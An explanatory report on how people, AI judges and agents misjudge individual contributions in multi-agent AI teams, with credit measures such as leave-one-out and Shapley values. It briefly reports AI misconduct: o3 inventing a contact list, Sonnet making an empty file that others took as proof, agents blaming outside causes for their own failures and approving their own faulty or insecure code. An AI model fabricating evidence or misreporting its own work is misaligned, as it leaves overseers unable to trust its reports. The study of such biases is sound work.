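# Biases in judging individual contributions within multi-agent AI workflows

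## Agents working together and those who judge them

In a multi-agent workflow, several AI agents share one task and exchange messages and files. An agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, plus software that lets it act. It plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a browser or a code editor, observes the result and repeats the process. Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and usually reports the result. In *ProgRouter* (2026), a design that weighs the quality of a team's work against its cost, the coordinating agent plans the subtasks, sends each one to a worker such as an analyst or a coder, and changes the workflow as it runs.

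Teams vary widely in size. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how developers train such teams, cites a report by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot that its Kimi K2.6 model can run up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps. Most companies operate far below this scale. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government that consulted insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, found that deliberate teamwork between agents was still rare in mid-2026, with coding the main exception.

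Agents working together give the customer a single product, such as a program or a document. Judging how much each agent helped or harmed it means working backwards from that product. Managers face the same problem with human teams, and psychologists have studied their mistakes for more than a century. AI judges and people who oversee AI agents may or may not make the same mistakes.

### A team of three and its trace

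From here on, this report uses an invented team of three agents as its example. A company wants a program that finds duplicate invoices. The planner is also the orchestrator. It breaks the job down, instructs the other two agents and writes the final report for the company. The coder writes the program. The reviewer checks the code and sends it back if something is wrong. In one run, the coder's first version treats a bill for 100 euros and a bill for 100 dollars as duplicates. The reviewer spots the fault, the coder fixes it, and the planner reports that the program works.

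Researchers use teams much like this one. The experiments in *The Trace Is the State* (2026) include a three-agent chain for mathematics problems: a Reasoner guides the solution, an Actor works it out, and a Verifier checks it and gives the final answer. In the invoice team, the planner gives the final answer instead, so it has some control over how everyone's work looks from outside.

Job titles mean less in agent teams than they would in an office. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of agent teams (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), describes frameworks in which every agent runs on the same model and roles differ in little except their instructions. *ProgRouter* treats role and model as separate choices, so models of different sizes can fill the same role. "The coder" can therefore mean a set of instructions, a model, or one running copy of that model. An engineer can't do much with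 a low score for "the coder" without knowing which of these to change.

The raw material for any rating is the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. Qi and colleagues write it as

τ = ((i₀, u₀), (i₁, u₁), …, (i_H, u_H)),

where i_t is the agent active at step t, u_t is what it did, and H is the last step. The invoice trace would start with (planner, split the job), (coder, wrote the matching routine) and (coder, ran the tests). Later comes (reviewer, reported the currency fault), and the last entry is (planner, wrote the report). Zhang prefers a graph to a list, with events for creating sub-agents, delegating, sending messages, using tools, returning results, merging them and stopping.

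A trace is a good record, but it can be hard to use. Each agent works from its own context, and Reid and colleagues warn that the information needed to reconstruct a decision may be scattered across several contexts. The trace may also include an agent's written reasoning, which may not match the strategy the agent acted on. Qi and colleagues point out that errors also tend to surface late. If the reviewer had missed the currency fault, it might have been noticed only when a supplier complained about an unpaid bill, many steps after the coder made the mistake.

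Engineers read traces after a failure, and overseers are supposed to read them while the work goes on. Agents produce text faster than people can read it, so Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search, group and summarise traces for human reviewers. An AI judge can read far more of the record than a person can. The company that ordered the invoice program will probably read only the planner's report.

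### Who rates, and what hangs on the rating

A rater is whoever scores an agent's work. It may be a human overseer, who may have read the report and parts of the trace, or an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to score or compare the work of other models or agents. Agents also rate one another, often as part of their job. For example, the reviewer rates the coder when it rejects the code. An agent rates itself whenever it describes its own work. The planner rates both itself and the other two agents when it reports to the company what each of them did.

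The company can use these scores to decide which agent to keep, retrain, trust with access to the payment system, or blame when a supplier goes unpaid. A rating can also serve as the reward during training, which is the number the model is trained to increase. Errors in the rating then carry over into the model. For example, if the judge overrates agents that write long messages, the model will learn to write them. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 23 attach reward signals to individual agents, ten to roles and eight to the orchestrator.

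Blame can be hard to assign even when everyone can see what happened. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name instead of pointing out that no list existed. Other agents took the file as proof, and four of them searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The operators eventually banned o3, citing months of false information. The ban may well have been fair given o3's whole record, but banning one agent is a crude way to assign blame for this episode, since Sonnet created the file that convinced the others.

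### Random error and bias

Raters make both random errors, called noise, and consistent errors in one direction, called bias. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, illustrates the two with teams at a shooting range. Some teams scatter their shots widely, others hit consistently to one side of the target, and a team can do both.

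For ratings, write a score as s = c + b + e. Here c is what the work deserves by some stated measure, b is the bias, and e is a random error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The mean of n independent scores has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

Suppose the coder's work deserves 70 out of 100, and an AI judge scores it 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A single score then has a root-mean-square error of about 11.7 points. Averaging nine scores reduces the error to 10.2, but averaging more scores from the same judge can't bring it below 10.

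Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score student essays at least three times each and found that averaging the repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate. Using different raters helps only to the extent that their biases differ. Three overseers who have all read the planner's report but none of the trace may agree closely, but their average will keep whatever slant the report gave them.

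Six biases matter most for agent teams. The first two of them have long histories in research on human raters.

In the *halo effect*, an overall impression pulls scores on separate qualities towards one another. An overseer who likes the planner's clear prose may also score its plan as sound and its instructions as precise without checking either.

*Severity* is a rater's general tendency to score low or high. Two AI judges may both score the reviewer above the coder, but one gives them 80 and 60 while the other, more severe judge gives them 60 and 40.

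*Outcome bias* means judging a step by how the whole task turned out. If the planner skips a final round of tests, a rater may call the decision efficient when the program works and reckless when it fails, though the planner had the same information in both cases.

*Visibility bias* is the tendency to give agents more credit or blame than their work merits because the rater sees more of it. The planner's report is the first thing the company opens, while the reviewer's one-line message about currencies is deep in the trace, so the planner may get credit for a rescue the reviewer performed.

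*Role bias* is a change in rating caused by an agent's title, name or rank when the work is the same. An overseer shows role bias by scoring the same code higher after someone renames the coder "senior architect".

*Self-serving bias* is the tendency to take more credit for success than blame for failure. A planning agent shows this bias if it attributes working programs to its own good planning and broken ones to a coding agent in its reports.

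A single severe judge who takes ten points off every agent doesn't change how the three agents rank. Severity matters when different judges score different agents, or when the company drops any agent that scores below 50. The AI judges in Sunkavalli's study differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all of them tracked human scores about equally well. Visibility, role and self-serving bias, by contrast, shift credit from one agent to another. When the invoice team's job goes well, all three favour the planner, so they don't cancel out. When it goes badly, they may favour different agents, because a prominent agent is also easy to blame.

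Claims about severity and the halo effect need caution because researchers have used such terms inconsistently. In *Rating the Ratings*, a review of more than twenty articles on human ratings, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found that some researchers defined leniency as scoring a person above what their performance deserves, which assumes that somebody knows the true level. Others compared the average score with the midpoint of the scale, which assumes that the average worker performs at the midpoint, even though employers hire and train people to perform above that level. The same problems arise with agents. If a company has already dropped its weak agents, a fair judge should give the remaining ones high scores, so the company needs a measure of what an agent contributed before it can call any score too high.

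### What carries over from human teams

Most of the evidence on these biases comes from people rating people. It suggests predictions about raters of AI agents, but these are supported only where researchers have tested them on AI judges or on people overseeing AI. For example, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate other people's medical decisions and gambles after telling them the outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated one of the experiments with 692 participants. If outcome bias also affects AI judges, they will mark down a sensible plan after a failed run. Testing this requires showing judges the same plan with different outcomes.

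Language models learn from human writing, which is full of praise and blame, so there is some reason to expect such predictions to hold. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the origin of 32 cognitive biases in two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on the example instructions and answers used in the other's later training. Models with the same pretraining, the long first phase on a mass of text, had more similar biases than models that shared only the later data. So the biases seem to come mainly from pretraining.

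This evidence offers only limited support because both models are small by the standards of 2026, and they answered questions about invented scenarios rather than scoring a teammate's work from a trace. They also did not always show the same bias as humans. On one test of belief bias, where prior beliefs interfere with judging whether an argument is valid, T5 scored 0.50 after its later training and OLMo scored −0.32, with positive scores indicating bias in the human direction. A known human bias is a good reason to look for the same bias in an AI judge, but the judge may have the opposite one.

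The case that biases seen in human teams carry over to multi-agent workflows is simpler for human overseers, because the raters are still people. Someone who gives too much credit to the most visible member of a human team has no obvious reason to stop when the team consists of agents. Some habits may get worse, since Reid and colleagues expect reviewers to trust automated output too much and to approve requests by reflex when too many arrive. However, people may hold software to different standards than they hold a colleague, and studies of human teams cannot show whether they do.

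However, AI agents allow checks that human teams don't. The company can rerun the invoice job without the reviewer, and it can remove the titles from the trace before a judge reads it. These checks don't prevent bias, but they can reveal biases that would go unnoticed in a human team. Reruns cost money and can end differently from the same starting point, so one rerun proves little. Removing titles doesn't always hide an agent's role, because a message that assigns tasks still looks like a planner's.

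An AI judge also has no career or friendships to protect, whereas a manager may score generously to avoid a quarrel or to look like a good manager. One of the definitions that Saal and colleagues collected describes halo as a rater's "inability or unwillingness" to tell the qualities of someone's work apart. An AI judge should mostly lack the unwillingness, but that is no reason to expect less of the biases that come from how a rater takes in information, such as visibility bias. Training can also introduce other sources of bias. Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges may defer to the agents they evaluate, or miss those agents' mistakes because they make the same ones.

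## Deciding what an agent's contribution is

The company can use reruns to see what an agent contributed, but it first has to choose what to compare. It might rerun the invoice job without the reviewer or with a different instruction from the planner, and that choice can greatly change an agent's score.

### What the team loses without an agent

The simplest measure is the *leave-one-out value*, the drop in the result when the company removes one agent and keeps the rest. If N is the whole team and v(S) is the result that a group S achieves, the leave-one-out value of agent i is

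v(N) − v(N without i).

Suppose the company runs the invoice job many times with every possible group of agents and counts how often it gets a working program. The coder alone succeeds in 40 per cent of runs. Adding either the planner or the reviewer raises this to 60 per cent, and adding both raises it to 90 per cent. Groups without the coder never succeed.

Without the planner, the team's success falls from 90 points to 60, so the planner's leave-one-out value is 30. The reviewer's is also 30, and the coder's is 90. These values add up to 150, which is more than the team's total of 90, because leave-one-out credits each agent with every point that would be lost without it. The coder achieves 40 points alone, the coder and planner add 20 as a pair, the coder and reviewer add another 20, and the last 10 appear only when all three take part. Leave-one-out therefore counts each pair's 20 points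 twice and the last 10 points three times.

This is not a defect if the company only wants to know whether to drop the planner, because it can weigh the 30 points of success it would lose against the cost of running the planner. *PublicAgent* (2025) used this kind of test on a system that analyses open data, removing one specialist at a time and letting the orchestrator fill the gap. Reports written without the analysis agent lost 76 to 100 per cent of comparisons with the full team's reports, depending on the underlying model. That is strong evidence for keeping the analysis agent, since the orchestrator was free to improvise a replacement. The orchestrator itself stayed in every run, so the test doesn't measure its contribution.

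Leave-one-out gives misleading values when agents can stand in for one another. If the company runs two identical coders and needs only one, removing either changes nothing, so each has a value of zero. If the company dropped both because of those zeros, it would have no program. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) includes an example of the same problem, in which three agents all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each gets a leave-one-out value of zero, while an equal split would give each of them 4.67.

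### Sharing out the whole result

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does produce that equal split. It is an agent's added value averaged over every order in which the team could assemble:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every group S without agent i, and n is the number of agents. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the agents in which exactly the members of S come before i.

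In a third of the possible orders, the planner arrives last, after the coder and reviewer, and adds 30 points. In a sixth, it arrives when only the coder is there and adds 20. In the other half, it arrives before the coder and adds nothing. The planner's Shapley value is therefore 30/3 + 20/6, or 13.3. The reviewer's is the same and the coder's is 63.3, which makes 90 in total. Splitting each part of the 90 equally among the agents it depends on gives the same values. The planner then gets half of the 20 points it adds with the coder and a third of the 10 that depend on all three agents.

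Now suppose a rater who has read the planner's report splits the 90 points as 50, 35 and 5.

| Agent | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value | Rater's split | Rater's error against Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 30 | 13.3 | 50 | +36.7 |
| Coder | 90 | 63.3 | 35 | −28.3 |
| Reviewer | 30 | 13.3 | 5 | −8.3 |
| Total | 150 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Visibility bias would produce this pattern, but the size of the errors depends on the measure. If the company scaled the leave-one-out values down to total 90, the three agents would deserve 18, 54 and 18, and the rater's errors would be +32, −19 and −13. The rater favours the planner by either measure, but the reviewer's shortfall grows by more than half.

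The Shapley value suits decisions about dividing a fixed sum, such as paying three suppliers who each provided an agent, or splitting a training reward. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and an agent's shares from two separately scored results can be added. It is a poor guide to which agents to drop. If two identical coders make up a team that scores 90, each gets 45, even though the company could drop either one without lowering the score.

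*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley values to divide a team's reward among a planner, a database agent and an analyst. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. It is useful that an agent that makes the team worse can get a negative share. The paper also argues that an agent gains almost nothing by duplicating another agent's work. This is true of an agent that only repeats another's message, because it has nothing to repeat when the other agent is absent, so it gets no credit. But an agent that does the same work independently gets half the credit, as the two coders do.

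### What takes the missing agent's place

Both measures require someone to decide what happens at the missing agent's turn. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares three ways of computing Shapley values: removing an agent, replacing the model it runs on and improving its prompt. Removing an agent lowered success in 91 per cent of cases. In teams with a central orchestrator, removing it did the most damage, with values between 0.16 and 0.34 on a scale where 1 means success on every task. Replacing a model had a much smaller effect, with a median of 0.012, and in 46 per cent of cases the team did better afterwards.

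Removing one coding agent lowered the team's performance by more than 0.6, while improving its prompt raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. The first number matters to a company choosing which agents to include, and the second to an engineer choosing whose prompt to work on. An overseer's low score for that agent might be badly wrong as a guide to the first choice but about right as a guide to the second.

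Smaller differences in how to model absence may not matter. An experimenter can delete an agent's message, so that later agents never learn it had a turn, or replace the message with an empty placeholder, so that the agent seems present but silent. Chen, Sun and colleagues expected that the two methods could give different answers. In *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration* (2026, since revised as *The Trace Is the State*), they tried both on the Reasoner in their team of Reasoner, Actor and Verifier, and found no detectable difference across 150 mathematics questions (p = 0.92). The choice looks harmless in that team, but it might matter more where silence has a meaning, for example if the invoice coder treats no reply from the reviewer as approval.

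### Quality given what the agent knew

The company can't judge an agent's decision by its result alone, because a good decision can contribute nothing and a reckless one can succeed by luck. It needs to compare the decision with what else the agent could have done at that moment.

Chen and colleagues measure the contribution of an agent's message by replaying the run. They stop at the point where the agent is about to write, keep everything it has read unchanged, and have the same model write several alternative messages. The rest of the team then continues several times from each alternative. The credit for a message is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives.

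Suppose the invoice planner writes four versions of its instructions and the team continues four times from each. The versions lead to three, two, two and one working programs. The best version has a success rate of 0.75, against an average of 0.42 for the other three, so its credit is +0.33. The worst version gets −0.33 by the same calculation.

A test for outcome bias needs this standard. If the planner skips the final round of tests, its credit depends on how skipping and testing compare across many continuations, and very little on whether the program happened to work the first time. The standard is suited to giving feedback on particular decisions and choosing what to retrain.

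Comparing each instruction with the alternatives the planner could have given is a bad way to decide whether to keep the planner. An agent whose instructions are always equally excellent gets zero credit for each one, because its alternatives are just as good. The credit also depends on teammates. Clear instructions that the coder always misreads will score badly, even if the planner had no information showing that the coder would misread them.

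### Responsibility for a failure

Suppose the coder introduces a currency fault, the reviewer misses it, and the planner reports that the program works. The program would still fail without the reviewer, so the leave-one-out measure assigns the reviewer no blame, even though catching such faults was its whole job.

Shapley values don't help much with failed runs either, because the shares have to add up to the team's score, which may be zero. Yang and colleagues therefore use them only for successes. For failures, they find the first error, penalise it, and give credit to agents that try to repair it. Earlier work on single models had marked every step after the first mistake as invalid. In a team, that rule would penalise the reviewer for reporting the coder's mistake.

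The first error is a sensible place to start if the company wants to know what to fix, but it is a less convincing way to decide who is to blame. If the planner never mentioned that invoices come in several currencies, the first error may be the planner's. Engineers also use replay to find the step that caused a failure, but here a better message from either the coder or the reviewer would have prevented the failure, so replay doesn't single out one step. To divide the blame between them, the company has to say what each agent was supposed to do.

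### Rerunning the team

Researchers can estimate either the leave-one-out or the Shapley value directly by running smaller teams and measuring their performance. Leave-one-out requires running the full team, then running it again without each agent in turn, which means 4 versions of the team for three agents and 11 for ten. The exact Shapley value requires running every possible group of agents, which means 7 versions for three agents and 1,023 for ten. For large teams, researchers can only sample some of the orders in which agents could join.

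Each version also needs many runs. With 20 runs per team, the reviewer's leave-one-out value of 30 points would have a standard error of about 13 points. Reducing that error to 3 points would take about 370 runs per team, and differences between agents of less than 3 points would still be hard to detect.

A rerun can start from the beginning or partway through the original trace. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the trace up to the missing agent's first turn and regenerating only what follows. If the missing agent is the reviewer, the coder's first version keeps its fault, and the rerun shows what happens to that program without a review. A rerun from the beginning might never contain the fault, so the company would learn more about reviewers in general and less about what this one did.

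An AI judge often scores the output, and its errors then become part of the standard too. Jiang and colleagues had a judge mark the same medical answers three times against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no items worth points. On 22 per cent of 206 items, the three verdicts split two to one for at least one group of agents. In one case the verdicts differed on whether a general mention of chronic disease counted as raising HIV and kidney disease. A company that uses such scores as its standard may blame a rater for disagreeing with a verdict that might change if the marking were repeated.

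### Replaying from a fixed point

Replay takes less computation than rerunning the whole job because it keeps everything before the chosen step. It is exact only if the trace holds everything that the later agents read. According to Chen and colleagues, a system must record the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of each tool, any memory that lasts between steps, and the orchestrator's decisions about which agent does what. If the invoice coder's tests altered invoices in the company's live database, restoring the messages would leave those changes in place.

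Replay works well under good conditions. With four continuations for each alternative in a two-agent team, its rankings correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations. Two such references correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A model trained to predict the values without running any continuations reached 0.29. A two-agent team trained on the credit from replay solved 82.8 per cent of one set of mathematics problems, compared with 74.5 per cent for a team trained on a shared score.

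Rankings of the first agent's alternatives are less reliable in longer chains. The same researchers split the continuations into two halves and compared how the alternatives ranked in each half. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.16 with three and 0.01 with ten. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the correlation was 0.46 when two agents each spoke twice. In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, so its wording barely affects the answer, and random variation hides the small effect it has.

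The researchers' reliability formula suggests that the chain of ten would need over 200 continuations per alternative to match the chain of two. For an agent that matters this little, it may be better to report that the data show no reliable difference between its messages than to publish a ranking.

### Reading support from a single trace

Jiang and colleagues calculate each agent's contribution, which they call the Semantic Shapley Value, without any reruns. Their method starts from the finished answer and marks the statements that earned points. A language model then traces each of these back through the earlier statements that support it until it reaches statements with no source among the agents' messages. Each link is attributed to the agent that made it. The method uses the links to identify which groups of agents were enough to support each scored statement, and computes Shapley values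 from these groups.

One of their examples has four agents working on a patient's record. Agent A extracts the signs and symptoms, B diagnoses a heart attack from them, C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the record, and D writes the prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and needs either A and B together or C alone. C gets 6.7 points for it, and A and B get 1.7 each. The prescription is worth 20 points and needs A, B and D, so they get 6.7 each and C gets nothing.

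On 50 medical questions, the single-trace method's rankings of agents had a correlation of 0.814 with rankings by exact Shapley values, which were computed by rerunning groups of agents. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for an AI judge that simply divided the credit between the agents. The single-trace method needed about 14 model calls per question, 85.7 per cent fewer than the 96 needed for the exact values. With four agents, the reduction rose to 93.3 per cent, but the correlation fell to 0.665.

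The test conditions were favourable in two ways. The three agents worked independently on separate parts of the question, a condition under which the theory says the two kinds of Shapley value agree, and the researchers left out the rubric items on which the judge gave inconsistent answers. The invoice team has neither advantage. The comparison with the AI judge is still striking, because both methods were allowed the same number of calls. Asking a judge to trace the support for each point seems to work better than asking it how much credit each agent deserves.

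The method has its own biases. In one case, two agents identified the same skin disease, but it credited only one of them. Jiang and colleagues also found that it slightly underestimates agents late in the chain, which often combine or rewrite other agents' findings. In a medical safety team, however, the gap was much larger. The agent that decided on the next step received 22 per cent of the credit from the single trace, while its removal accounted for 78 per cent of the leave-one-out losses. A rater who gave this agent half the credit would seem to overrate it by the first measure and underrate it by the second.

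Credit is also a poor measure of how much damage an agent could do. In another of their workflows, a final agent only merged and formatted the other agents' work and earned very little credit. When the researchers corrupted it, the team's score collapsed. For a company deciding which agent to guard most closely, that kind of test is more useful than credit.

### What the company has to decide for itself

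More runs would make all these estimates more precise, but the company would still have to decide what counts as a good result and how much weight to give each part of it. If the company scores only whether the invoice program works, the reviewer gets no credit for making the code easier to maintain. In the medical example, C would have earned more if the diagnosis had been worth 20 points and the prescription 10.

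The equal split of joint gains is also a choice. The planner and coder earn 20 points together that neither would earn without the other, and the Shapley value gives each of them 10. The company might think the coder deserves more for doing most of the work, or that the planner does because good plans are rare. Weighted versions of the Shapley value allow unequal splits, but no experiment can determine the weights.

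Jiang and colleagues warn against reading contribution scores as definitive measures of responsibility. If the coder gets everything right the first time and the reviewer checks the code carefully and finds nothing, a measure based on that run alone gives the review no credit because it changed nothing. Averaged over many runs, the same reviewer is worth 30 points by one measure and 13.3 by another. I expect most companies would want to pay for the careful check anyway, much as they pay for insurance in years without a fire, but a company that pays only for results could refuse without contradicting itself.

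## Choosing who does the rating

Rerunning the invoice team hundreds of times would cost the company far more than most jobs are worth, so someone will usually have to score the work. That could be an employee, an AI judge, one of the other agents or the agent that did the work. Employers face much the same choice between ratings from bosses, colleagues and the employees themselves, and psychologists have spent decades comparing those ratings.

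### How well people agree

*Inter-rater reliability* is the correlation between the scores that two raters of the same kind give to the same people. It is 1 when the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when one rater's scores don't help predict the other's. Conway and Huffcutt (1997), in *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings*, pooled earlier studies and found an average reliability of .50 for supervisors, .37 for peers and .30 for subordinates.

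Different kinds of rater agreed even less. Supervisors' scores correlated at .34 with peers' scores. People's ratings of their own work correlated at .22 with their supervisors' ratings and at .19 with their peers'. Noise in each rater's scores explains part of the gap. Michael Harris and John Schaubroeck corrected for measurement error in a 1988 meta-analysis and found a correlation of .62 between supervisors' and peers' ratings, but only .35 between supervisors' ratings and self-ratings.

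Supervisors' ratings may be more reliable than these older studies suggest. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* put their reliability at .52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts it at .65, based on 132 samples and a method that keeps the largest ones from dominating. In the newer analysis, reliability was lower for ratings of managers (.57) than of other workers (.68), and Conway and Huffcutt also found better agreement on simpler jobs. If the same holds for AI agents, raters will disagree more about the planner than about the coder.

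### Bias or a different view

Random error explains only a small part of the disagreement. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed scores for about 4,500 managers, each rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. Raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in one data set and 53 per cent in the other. The managers' performance accounted for 21 and 25 per cent, and random error for 11 and 18 per cent.

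It helps to split the bias b from the earlier formula in two. Rater i's score for person j is then

s_ij = c_j + a_i + g_ij + e,

where a_i is how generous or severe the rater is with everyone, and g_ij is what this rater sees in, or reads into, this particular person. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, estimated both parts from supervisors' ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer. General severity explained 17 to 22 per cent of the variation, depending on how they averaged the scores, and g explained 26 to 34 per cent. This was after training in which the raters practised on mock assessments and compared their scores. In 29 work teams, Greguras, Robie and colleagues (2007), in *A social relations analysis of team performance ratings*, found that g explained more than either the colleague's general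 standing or the rater's severity.

A company can correct for severity by comparing raters' averages if the raters have scored the same agents. It can't remove g that way, because g varies with each pair of rater and agent.

Some of g may be accurate, though. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* (Lance, Hoffman and colleagues, 2008) argues that bosses, peers and subordinates disagree partly because they see different behaviour. A manager may be patient with the boss and short with subordinates, so their ratings can differ and both be accurate. If the differences were pure bias, they should be unrelated to outside measures of ability. Lance and others had tested this earlier on 261 US Air Force mechanics, comparing the distinctive part of each source's ratings with aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of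 the 16 correlations were statistically significant in the expected direction, and a study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties gave similar results.

So the differences contain some real information, but these tests don't establish how much. Other evidence suggests that a rater's position matters little. According to *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions on convergence*, raters at the same level of an organisation disagree as much as raters at different levels. Similarly, in Conway and Huffcutt's averages, peers agreed with one another (.37) only slightly more than with supervisors (.34).

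Two peers may still have worked with the same person on different projects. To allow for this, Jackson and colleagues borrowed a figure from assessment centres, where observers watch candidates do several exercises. About a third of the variation in those scores came from observers noticing that candidates did better on some exercises than others. If a third of the disagreement between supervisors also reflects real differences in performance, a reliability of .50 rises to about .67. The borrowed figure is a rough guess, but making some allowance seems fairer than treating all disagreement as error.

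The invoice team's raters could disagree for the same reason. The company's overseer may score the coder on the finished program, while the reviewer has also seen three bad drafts. Unlike most employers, the company can test this explanation by giving both raters the same trace.

### People rating themselves

In *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), Heidemeier and Moser pooled 128 samples and again found a correlation of .22 between people's ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings of them. In Western samples, the self-ratings were higher by about a third of a standard deviation, which puts the average self-rating above roughly 63 per cent of supervisors' ratings. The low correlation is a bigger problem than the inflation. If everyone inflated their ratings equally, a company could subtract the excess, but subtracting the same amount from every self-rating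 wouldn't change how they rank people.

The true shares of a joint effort can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so adding up people's estimates of their own shares can reveal overclaiming. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much each spouse contributed to various household activities, and the two spouses' estimates of their own shares often added up to more than 100 per cent. Spouses also claimed too much responsibility for causing arguments, so vanity can't be the only reason people overclaim. People remember more of their own efforts than of anyone else's, so overclaiming is partly a visibility bias.

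Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley reported in 2016 that overclaiming increases with the size of the group. Small errors add up in a large team. If three people each claim 40 per cent, the total is 120 per cent, but if ten people each claim 15 per cent, the total is 150 per cent, even though each claim is fewer percentage points above a fair share.

It is only a prediction that AI agents will overclaim too. The coder works mostly from its own context, which contains little of the reviewer's work, so it might overclaim for the same reason a spouse does. The planner reads more of the other agents' messages and might overclaim less. The company could test for overclaiming without knowing the true shares by asking all three agents to estimate their own and checking whether the total exceeds 100%. The experiments on agents described below measure blame and leniency, not overclaiming.

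### Agents rating themselves

People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on character or lack of skill. Psychologists call this the actor-observer asymmetry. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this asymmetry with 200 traces of failed jobs. GPT-5.1 wrote the traces so that the fault could lie either with the agent or with something outside it, such as vague instructions. In half of the traces an agent worked for a person, and in the other half a planner instructed an executor.

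Each model judged each trace twice, once as the agent that had done the work and once as an outside auditor, and chose between an internal and an external cause each time. The table gives the number of traces, out of 100 of each kind, on which the verdict changed with the role. "Lenient" means that the model blamed the agent when acting as the auditor but blamed outside causes when acting as the agent, and "harsh" means the reverse.

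| Model | Agent and person: lenient | Agent and person: harsh | Planner and executor: lenient | Planner and executor: harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

Some verdicts on cases this ambiguous would change on a second reading even if the role stayed the same. These chance changes should go in both directions, so the "harsh" columns give a rough idea of how common they are. Subtracting the harsh changes from the lenient ones leaves a net lenient shift on 13 to 26 of the 100 traces with a planner and an executor. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles on 94 of the 100 traces of agents working with people, so its low figure there doesn't show that it judges itself fairly.

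Because these traces have no right answer, they show that the judgements are inconsistent, not that they are wrong. Li and colleagues also used financial questions and database queries, where they could check whether the agent had received enough evidence to answer. Three models named the right kind of cause in only 34 to 56 per cent of cases. They changed their verdict in 18 to 53 per cent of cases when the prompt switched their role between defensive executor and critical observer, so some of that shift comes from following the prompt.

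The researchers then trained a small model to write down its role's first reaction, argue the opposite and check both against the evidence. It was right in 71 per cent of the financial cases and 61 per cent of the database cases. Its verdict still changed with the role in 12 per cent of the financial cases and 22 per cent of the database cases.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for self-serving bias. It gave 800 agents a game that 764 people had already played in pairs. Each player picks a spot on a scale from safe with low rewards to dangerous with high rewards. The pair goes to the midpoint between their choices, where it either collects a reward or meets a predator. Each player then divides the credit or blame between the two players on a scale from 0 to 1.

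People claimed 0.081 more credit than blame on average, and agents claimed 0.031 more, less than half as much. The agents all ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold, so their figure may not hold for current models. It also can't be compared directly with the results of Li and colleagues, who forced a choice between two causes, whereas Okada and colleagues let players divide responsibility.

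Self-rating often means asking an agent to check what it has just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same code or action under two conditions. It appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier turn. The models were often more lenient when it appeared in their own turn.

In one test, a model rated code it had written. When the code was in the user's message, the model scored a randomly chosen working program above a randomly chosen faulty one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when the code was in the model's previous turn, and to 89 per cent when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response. The scores of faulty programs rose most. In another test, planted comments had tricked models into writing insecure code, and self-rating made the models up to five times as likely to approve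 it.

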